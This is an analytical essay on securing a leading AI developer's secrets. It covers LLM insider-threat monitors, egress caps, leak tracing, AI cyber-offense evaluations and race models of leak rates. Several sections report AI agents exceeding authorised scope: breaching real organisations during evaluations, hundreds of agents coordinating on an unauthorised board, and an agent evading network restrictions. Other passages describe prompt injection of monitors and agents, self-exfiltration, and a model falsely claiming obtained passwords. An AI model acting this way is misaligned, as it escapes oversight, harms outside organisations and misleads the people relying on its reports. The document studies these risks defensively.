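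Language models could help detect thefts like Linwei Ding's from Google. According to prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Software that looks for known files could easily miss the new PDFs, but a language model could recognise that they described Google's chips. The pace of his uploads would have been harder to spot, because a thousand files in a year is about four per working day, and software that keeps updating its baseline may come to treat that as normal.

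### Tests on simulated companies

Companies rarely share their employees' messages or details of thefts, so researchers mostly test these systems on invented data. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, by Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), uses 18 months of synthetic logs from an imaginary company. Of its 2,000 employees, 99 leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage systems.

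The researchers' system divides each person's activity into overlapping windows of ten events. For each window, it finds the three most similar earlier windows from the same person. A language model compares the new window with these three and gives it 17 risk scores, including scores for after-hours work and USB drive use. Another model processes the scores in order and labels each window malicious or harmless.

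The best version caught 94 percent of the malicious windows, but only 49 percent of the windows it flagged were malicious. Since 46 percent of the whole sample was malicious, this was barely better than flagging everything. The figures imply that the system flagged about 85 percent of the harmless windows. These came from shortly before and after each attack, so they were probably harder to classify than an ordinary day's work. The models were also small, and a leading developer would not have to rely on them. On logs from a simulated network intrusion, the system did no better than chance.

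*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models, most of them much larger, on another synthetic company, where three employees become threats during 51 simulated days. On records from before any of the three misbehaved, eight models flagged about one of 48 innocent people, a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent. The worst model flagged 39.

Each model then examined the full record of everyone it had flagged during the main test. The worst model had again flagged 39 innocent people, and at this stage it cleared 38 of them. All ten models caught the two insiders who counted in the main ranking. Catching the third insider, a careless employee who put a password or key in a code proposal, required a separate scan, because the main system raised an alert only after two suspicious signs.

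The models had more trouble telling a thief from a victim. In the simulated records, one insider phoned a colleague, and within minutes someone signed in to the colleague's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the colleague was innocent, while the other eight still treated him as a suspect. Some of the records even contained fields linking related events, which real logs often lack.

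Success on one synthetic dataset may not carry over even to another. Flynt cites work in which existing methods averaged 0.99 on the older CERT data but 0.83 on a newer simulation, using a score that combines the share of threats caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) also uses generated logs, in which 1 percent of the messages are threats. The alert-handling prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) was tested on only six invented alerts. It caught all the threats while fixed rules caught 75 percent, a difference of one alert.

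Outside attacks are easier to study because researchers can stage them on a test network. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and gave language models 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from an attack. Five common ways of organising the investigation each missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. The models often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although they may have searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

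The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3 percent of the attack alerts, and its scores imply that it escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. That is a large improvement with the same underlying model, but the test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. On a busy real network, the same rules would also fire on harmless web errors.

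### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a leading developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are leaking secrets. A detector catches 99 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags about five leakers and 50 innocent people, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags are leakers.

If a share p of staff are leakers, and the detector flags a share d of leakers and a share f of everyone else, the share of alarms that are true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When innocent people outnumber leakers by a thousand to one, this share depends far more on f than on d. Raising d from 99 to 100 percent would barely change it, while cutting f from 1 to 0.1 percent would make about half of the alarms true.

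An AI investigator can have much the same effect as a lower f. If it dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms and keeps the true ones, about 66 percent of the remaining alarms are true. Flynt's worst model dismissed 97 percent of its false alarms, so 95 percent is at least possible on simulated data. But an investigator may also dismiss true alarms. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, the ordinary designs dismissed about 40 percent of them or more.

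| Case | Leakers flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, five leakers | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Investigator dismisses 95% of false alarms and no true ones | 5 | 2.5 | 66% |
| Investigator also dismisses 40% of true alarms | 3 | 2.5 | 54% |
| Only one leaker, and the investigator dismisses no true alarms | 1 | 2.5 | 28% |

These figures assume the detector screens each person once. If it screens everyone daily with a 1 percent false-alarm rate each time, it produces about 12,500 false alarms in a working year. More than 600 would still reach people after the investigator's review, and the five caught leakers would account for less than 1 percent of the alarms people receive. A useful daily detector therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 1 percent.

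Security teams already deal with many false alarms. *CORTEX* (2025) describes companies that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites academic findings that up to about 99 percent are false, although industry reports give 40 to 45 percent. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that a language model needs three to five seconds per alert. At five seconds each, three instances in parallel could handle 50,000 alerts a day. But a small file can leave the network in less time than that, so the system would have to hold suspicious transfers until the model had assessed them.

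The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Pausing 50 uploads for a few minutes does little harm, but suspending 50 researchers could halt a project. Having fewer insiders also reduces the number of false alarms. With 20 insiders and a daily false-alarm rate of 1 percent, people would have to check one innocent colleague about every five working days. If AI agents do most of the research, the leader can record everything they do and suspend one on weak evidence without harming anyone's career, although containing such agents has its own difficulties.

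An insider who knows about the monitor can also try to deceive it with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the files or messages a language model reads so that the model follows them. For instance, a thief could add a note to a document claiming that the security team had approved the transfer. The investigating model should check such a claim against the approval records, which the thief can't edit.

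### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data protects weights even when nobody has identified the thief. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the leader lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold them, copying them out would take 100 days.

The delay gives the monitor many more chances to detect the theft. If it has a 5 percent chance of doing so each day, independently of other days, a thief who finishes in one day escapes detection 95 percent of the time. Over 100 days, the chance of escaping detection falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

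A thief could finish sooner by storing each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, so the theft takes 25 days and succeeds undetected about 28 percent of the time. Using ten separate exits with the same cap would cut the time by another factor of ten, so the leader has to limit the total leaving through all of them.

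When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced such limits, which it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". The system looks for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to finish the theft undetected. It didn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic's report on the new protections lists other controls, including a requirement that two people authorise sensitive access.

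A model that serves customers has to send data out, which complicates the calculation. If customers receive a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, at about four bytes each, legitimate traffic comes to about four terabytes a day, four times the size of the weights file. An attacker who controlled the servers might hide pieces of the file in the answers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. The company built it to detect tampering with its models, but it might also detect answers altered to carry stolen data.

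Caps still do nothing for insights, since a description of a few hundred words fits under any workable limit.

### Tracing a leak after it happens

After a leak, a company can use AI to look for the person responsible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives a custom model the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The model can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It identifies files or channels that contained the published information and lists who had access to them. The account comes from The Information, which relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the method has ever caught anyone.

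A company can trace a leak more easily when each reader has a different copy. RAND's level 4 includes canary traps, in which a company plants different false details in each copy and checks which version appears outside. A language model could instead vary harmless wording throughout a document. Each choice between two phrasings doubles the number of versions, so 13 choices give 8,192, enough to give each of 5,000 employees a different one. A leaker who retells the content in their own words removes most of these differences.

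Leak tracing also depends on seeing the leaked text. Journalists publish what sources give them, but a rival that receives a training recipe has good reason to keep it secret. Tracing therefore reveals little about the leaks that most help trailing developers, though fear of exposure may deter some people from leaking at all.

### What staff and the law will accept

Anthropic plans much broader monitoring. Its roadmap sets a goal, called "eyes on everything", of keeping central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and using AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI. As of 19 October, it had not announced meeting this goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February it also considered behavioural models that adapt as people's work changes, and continuous vetting for high-risk jobs, before choosing two other security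 projects.

Staff may react badly to being watched this closely. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring at work improved performance, and it found a small increase in stress. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, people who knew they were under surveillance cheated more than people who didn't. These studies mostly concern ordinary workplaces, and researchers who believe they are guarding something dangerous may be more tolerant of monitoring. But a leading researcher can easily find another job, and one who leaves because of the monitoring may take more knowledge to a competitor than the monitoring would have kept from leaking. Those who stay may move their conversations to personal phones, which the company can't search.

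American federal law generally lets employers monitor the accounts and computers they provide. New York requires employers to tell new employees in writing about this monitoring, and California gives employees the right to see much of the personal data their employer holds about them. Federal labour law protects most employees who discuss pay and working conditions, even if they have no union, and an employer may break that law by using a security monitor to spy on their organising.

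European rules are stricter. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. One reason was that the national courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. EU data-protection law generally forbids a company to let software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person, such as dismissal. In Germany, a company with a works council, which represents its employees, needs the council's agreement before it introduces software that can monitor them. A leader with European offices can probably let software pause a transfer by itself, but it should have a person review the evidence before punishing anyone.

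Tools that trace leaks can also identify whistleblowers. Since January 2026, California law has protected certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and required the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees have little reason to trust that channel if the company's monitoring software scans every message and records every login.

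### The monitor as a store of secrets

A monitor's records, like the logs of AI agents, combine material that the company otherwise keeps separate. Even ordinary staff messages are worth stealing. In 2023, an intruder took details of OpenAI's AI designs from an employee discussion forum without reaching the systems that held its code, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.

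A leader can reduce this risk by running the monitoring model on its own premises and requiring two people to approve any search of the raw records. It could also give each compartment its own monitor and allow only risk scores to leave the compartment. But dividing the records would make some attacks harder to detect. In Flynt's simulation, the phone call appeared in one employee's records and the suspicious login in another's, so a monitor with access to only one employee's records would have missed the connection.

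Deleting old records involves a similar trade-off. A leader that keeps only 30 days of logs exposes less to an intruder, but it would have deleted most of the evidence by the end of a theft as slow as Ding's.

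## AI in the hands of attackers, and leaks through the leader's own agents

Attackers can use an AI model to find flaws in a company's code, just as the company can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers exploit them. A leading developer also runs thousands of AI agents inside its own defences, and in 2026 some of these agents broke into other organisations' systems.

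### What each side has going for it

The leader has the best model first, often for months before it sells access to anyone. It can also search its own source code for flaws, and outsiders usually can't read that code. The leader can fix any flaw it finds, while an attacker can use one only until it is fixed.

An attacker needs just one way in and can choose when to try it, for example in the days between a patch's release and its installation.

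The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in internet-facing applications, weaknesses in remote-access services, misuse of valid accounts, or phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Phishing and stolen accounts can work even when the software has no flaws, and AI makes convincing messages easier to write.

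In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) guessed that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might also be enough to steal important insights from a leading American company. He assumed that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access were already passing on secrets, roughly the rate of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 200 would contain one spy on average. Both figures are a forecaster's assumptions, but the historical comparison gives the second some support.

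Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to the temptation to attack, the damage attacks do or the difficulty of carrying them out, and questions whether it is very useful to ask which side is favoured. A leader protecting secrets is concerned more narrowly with the chance that at least one theft succeeds while the secret is still valuable. A company can't undo the theft of a training recipe the way it can restore a damaged server from a backup.

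### Why more effort may help the attacker first

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in some kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army can't guard all of a long border, so if both armies grow a little, the invader gains more because it can mass its soldiers at a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the invader no longer has a gap to exploit.

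The same logic applies to software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. Each side finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. Each flaw has a p(1 − p) chance of being usable, so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

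| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

As AI improves, both sides find a larger share of the flaws and move down the table. This helps the attacker while the share is between 1 and 50 percent, and helps the defender above 50 percent. A leader with a better model than the attacker's can do well without finding nearly every flaw. If the leader finds 90 percent of the flaws and the attacker finds only 50 percent, the attacker has a 40 percent chance of finding a usable one.

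The defender's late advantage depends on installing the fixes. Suppose both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, but the leader has installed fixes for only 90 percent of those it found. The chance of a usable flaw is then 68 percent, instead of 9.5 percent if it had installed them all. Further improvements in AI would barely help the leader unless they also sped up its repairs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a leader may lose its performance advantage as a field approaches a ceiling. Applied to security, this implies that once every good model can find nearly every flaw, having a slightly better one hardly matters, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

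*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result assumes defenders invest. A leading AI developer has strong reasons to, but the small companies and volunteers who maintain some of its software may not. New code also brings new flaws, so a developer that uses AI to write software faster has more code to check.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument applies much less well to people than to software. Code has a finite number of flaws, and a repaired flaw normally stays repaired, but an employee who recognises one deceptive message may still fall for the next. A leader could therefore reach the favourable end of the table for break-ins through its own code and still lose insights through its staff.

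### What attacking models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes the most useful series of measurements. One measure is the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks of about 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024.

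Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and the test was too easy to measure them well. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also capped how much text each model could process per task, so these results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same models.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is a weakly defended network of about 20 computers with a 32-step attack route built into it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

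Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, is much closer to a leading developer's situation. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the model must take control of the research network. The range has stronger protections, and its builders did not deliberately include a way through them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Kimi K3's result comes from a joint British and American test published by CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart.

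| Model | Weights | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | step 11 of 32 on average | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | open | step 17 on average, finished in 1 of 10 runs | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | finished in 3 of 10 runs | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | closed | finished in 6 of 10 runs | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | not reported | never finished |
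| GPT-6 Astra | closed | not reported | finished in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | not reported | finished in all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is within the $1,000 budget RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, the lone hobbyist. RAND's class 4, a routine operation by a leading state, has a budget of up to $10 million, enough for nearly 60,000 such runs. In defining these classes, RAND assumes that skill is scarce and rises with money and staff. With access to a model like this, the skill available for the technical part of an attack would no longer depend on them.

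The test left out much that would protect a real developer. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI team watched the network or responded to alarms. The simulated network also lacked some recent patches and an important Windows protection that didn't work with the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models start closer to the research network than AISI had intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

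Some evidence suggests that attacking models are improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all the network-attack tasks and all the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks it scored 52 percent, against 51 for the older model. If a thief had to get past five independent checks with a 52 percent chance at each, the theft would go unnoticed only about 4 percent of the time. Monitoring may therefore hold up better than software barriers, at least for now.

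Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level of its own cyber scale. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to produce working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. When OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model found and used two that were previously unknown. OpenAI's assessment was preliminary, and the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". A leader whose systems meet Irregular's standard still has a defence against such a model, but one with an ordinary corporate network probably doesn't.

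### A window of four to seven months

An attacker can't normally download Astra, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, on cyber ranges. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

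The gap is much wider on some skills. For its report on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, CAISI tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the result. If American companies block most dangerous cyber requests, a follower that trains on their models' answers will learn little about such attacks. If this hypothesis is right, the length of the window depends partly on how well sellers keep these skills out of their models' answers.

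Other results suggest the window could be shorter. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and that Kimi K3 has now done so too. A success rate of one in ten may also be enough for an attacker who can try ten times, since the chance of at least one success is then 65 percent. On a monitored network, though, each failed attempt may alert the defender.

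This lag gives the leader time to repair flaws. If it searches its systems with its new model on the day of release, and open-weight models can find the same flaws four months later, it must repair 68 percent of the remaining flaws each month to have fixed 99 percent by then. With seven months, 48 percent a month is enough. A company that can patch its own servers the same day can manage either rate. The open-source projects that Anthropic scanned were slower. About seven months after the scanning programme began, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the reported flaws, though many of the reports were recent. A leader that waited for these projects would still have most of the known flaws unpatched when the next generation of attacks began.

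A leader that uses a model internally for two months before releasing it gets a two-month head start on attackers. But it may have no head start on the strongest ones. A state can have its own capable model that outsiders never test, or it can misuse the leader's product while that product is still the best available. Safeguards make misuse harder, but AISI's lag doesn't apply to an attacker who gets around them.

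The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027 and now tells organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Haigh acknowledged that the agency's advice is mostly the same as before, but more urgent.

### Attacks on real organisations

In the clearest public case of AI-run espionage, attackers used the leader's own product in this way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

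Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The account rests mainly on Anthropic's own records, and the company published few technical details that others could check. If it is accurate, a state was already saving a lot of skilled labour with a model much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy.

More recent cases are less well documented. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack kept some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. These cases are weak evidence about the risk to a leader's secrets, because disrupting a public service is a different task from quietly copying a research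 company's files. No public case shows an attacker using AI to steal a leading developer's weights, though a successful theft might never become public.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

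At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had also found agents probing American government websites over the summer. Press accounts differ on which of these incidents led to the company's next pause.

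| Developer | What its agents reached | How many took part | What the developer did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face's systems | about 700 of 1,200 agents | paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August |
| OpenAI, summer | American government websites, which they probed | not stated | paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, in September |
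| OpenAI, 20 September | an outside chatbot | one agent | stopped the training run, with the same wider pause |
| Anthropic, from April | three organisations | three models, number of agents not stated | halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. AISI found similar behaviour in an early version of GPT-6 Astra, according to a September report by The Next Web. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that difference is typical, more capable agents may need stricter containment than the ones they replace.

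### What an agent could carry out

In most of these cases, agents reached systems they had no permission to use. The public accounts don't describe any loss of weights or training methods, and there is no sign that the agents were trying to help a competitor. The cases matter for secrecy because the barrier that contains an agent often protects the company's secrets too. The chatbot incident comes closest to a leak, because a question to an outside service sends text out of the company. If that text described an unsolved research problem, the service's owner could learn from it what the leader was working on.

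The Hugging Face case also raises doubts about compartments staffed by AI instances. A leader can give one group of agents a training recipe and another the data, but this protects little if the groups can find a way to communicate. The agents in the Hugging Face case were in an evaluation, where OpenAI may have had weaker controls than around its most valuable research. Even so, detection would have been too slow to stop an insight from leaking. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

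When a developer runs many agents, even very rare failures matter. If each of the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform had a one in ten million chance per day of sending a secret outside, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 67 percent. At one in a hundred million, it would be 10 percent. This assumes the agents act independently. If they influence one another, as they may have in the Hugging Face attack, leaks may be rarer but involve hundreds of agents at once.

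An attacker could also supply the motive that the agents in these incidents lacked. Prompt injection, for instance through a web page or software package, might get a research agent to send out whatever it is working on. The attacker would then have an insider without having recruited a person. Dean's forecast includes a more extreme case, self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to servers outside its developer's control. A cap on outgoing data would slow this as it would any other theft of weights.

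The safest arrangement is to isolate agents that have access to valuable insights from the outside. But research agents use outside papers, software and data, so someone has to check this material and bring it in, which takes time. A leader could let agents without secret knowledge search the internet and pass their findings inward through a one-way channel. Their searches might still show what the leader was interested in, but that would reveal much less than its results would.

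Pausing after an incident also reduces a leader's lead. In the earlier example, where the follower is 60 points behind, a leader that stopped all progress for two weeks would lose about five points of its lead. OpenAI's pauses covered only part of its work, so it probably lost less. But a leader that repeatedly has to pause because of its agents can lose some of its lead even if nothing leaks to its followers.

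## What race models predict as the leak rate falls to zero

How much a lower leak rate widens the lead depends on the follower's own research and on how long the race lasts. Gan's model combines these in one equation, which is easiest to follow when all speeds are constant.

### The follower's equation

A follower with own research speed a, at a distance G behind the leader, advances each month by

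a + δG

where δ is the leak rate. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap changes each month by v − a − δG.

The gap stops changing when spillovers exactly make up for the follower's slower research, which happens at

G = (v − a)/δ

Spillovers grow with the gap, so the follower gains ground when the gap is wider than its settled value, and the leader pulls away when it is narrower. The gap's distance from that value halves every 0.69/δ months.

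If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction δG/a compares what the follower receives from the leader with what it produces itself at the moment of the halt.

The earlier race, with its gap of 60 points, fits these formulas if one unit of capability is ten points, the leader's monthly progress. The illustrative values are then v = 1, a = 0.2, G = 6 and δ = 0.133. The settled gap is 0.8/0.133, or 6, which equals the current gap, so the gap stays constant. The catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. Because the leader gains one unit a month, the six-unit gap is also a raw lead of six months.

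### Two different limits

As the leak rate approaches zero, the settled gap and the catch-up time behave very differently.

| Leak rate per month | Settled gap | Catch-up time from a gap of 6 | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 6 | 12 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6.7% (half) | 12 | 16.5 months | 9.3 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| 1.3% (a tenth) | 60 | 25 months | 14.0 | 20.8 | 35.7 |
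| 0 | none | 30 months | 15.6 | 25.2 | 54 |

The settled gap, (v − a)/δ, doubles each time the leak rate δ halves, so it has no upper limit. With no leak, the gap widens by 0.8 units every month for as long as both sides keep going. This requires only that the leader does research faster than the follower.

The catch-up time from a given gap does have a limit. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is almost equal to x, so the formula approaches G/a, which is 30 months here. The follower then has to cover all six units by itself, at 0.2 units a month. Ending the leak completely makes the catch-up time two and a half times as long, which is the most that security measures can lengthen it.

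A leader gains more if it keeps going before it halts. After t months of total secrecy at full speed, the gap is 6 + 0.8t months, and the follower needs 30 + 4t months to close it. One year of total secrecy would therefore raise the catch-up time to 78 months, while with the original leak it would still be 12. The 78-month figure assumes that the follower's own research speed stays the same for more than six years, which is hard to believe, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that.

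Over a short period, cutting the leak by nine-tenths preserves the leader's gap nearly as well as ending it. After a year, the gap is 14.0 units with the reduced leak and 15.6 with none. The last tenth matters much more after five years, when the gaps are 36 and 54. A leader that expects the race to be over within two years therefore has little reason to make large sacrifices for the final few percent of secrecy.

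### How good the follower's own research is

All these results assume that a fifth of the follower's progress comes from its own work. The next table keeps the lead at six months and changes only that share.

| Follower's own speed | Leak rate that keeps the lead at six months | Catch-up time | Catch-up time with no leak | Lead after two years with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 12 months | 30 months | 25 months |
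| 0.5 | 8.3% | 8.3 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 6.7 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |

Perfect secrecy adds 18 months to the catch-up time in the first row and less than one month in the last. Halving the leak rate eventually doubles the lead in all three rows, but this takes longer where the leak was weaker to begin with. The lead gets halfway to its new value in about ten months in the first row and three and a half years in the last.

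Gan distinguishes these cases by the catch-up time. Both the catch-up time and the lead come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for slowing American AI development. It estimated that America's raw lead over China was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. It attributed the difference to distillation and to algorithms discovered in America.

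Gan's formula for the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

where u = δG/a. The ratio is close to 1 when spillovers are negligible and rises as the follower depends more on them. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, the ratio is 2, which makes u about 3.9. The share of progress from spillovers is u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent.

| Raw lead | Share of progress from spillovers | Catch-up time with no leak |
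|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | about 30 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 19 months |

Gan calculated the shares in this table. The last column is the raw lead divided by the share that the follower produces itself. The predicted effect of perfect secrecy varies more than threefold within the range that the AI Futures Project considered plausible. The estimate that the follower would catch up in a year if the leader halted matters just as much. With a raw lead of six months, a catch-up time of nine months would imply a 14-month lead with no leak, and a catch-up time of 15 months would imply a 56-month lead. Nobody has observed a leader halting, so the reliability of these predictions depends on the judgment behind them.

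The same uncertainty affects the choice between secrecy and other policies, such as export controls that slow the follower's research. Gan shows that, for small changes, the gain from slowing the follower's research is proportional to the raw lead, while the gain from reducing the leak is proportional to the catch-up time minus the raw lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, the two gains are equal, and a 10 percent cut in either the research or the leak adds about 0.6 months. If the raw lead is eight months instead, cutting the follower's research achieves about twice as much as the same percentage cut in the leak. If it is four months, cutting the leak achieves about twice as much.

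### When security can close only part of the leak

Let δ = c + r, where c is the part of the leak rate that security can close and r is the part that remains. Perfect security removes c, so the settled gap becomes (v − a)/r, which is δ/r times the original gap.

Nobody knows what share of the real leak is closable. If half is, perfect security would double the lead. In the example, the lead would grow from six months to 12, and the catch-up time from today's gap would rise to 16.5 months. If four-fifths is closable, perfect security would increase the lead fivefold, to 30 months. A tenfold increase would require closing nine-tenths of the leak.

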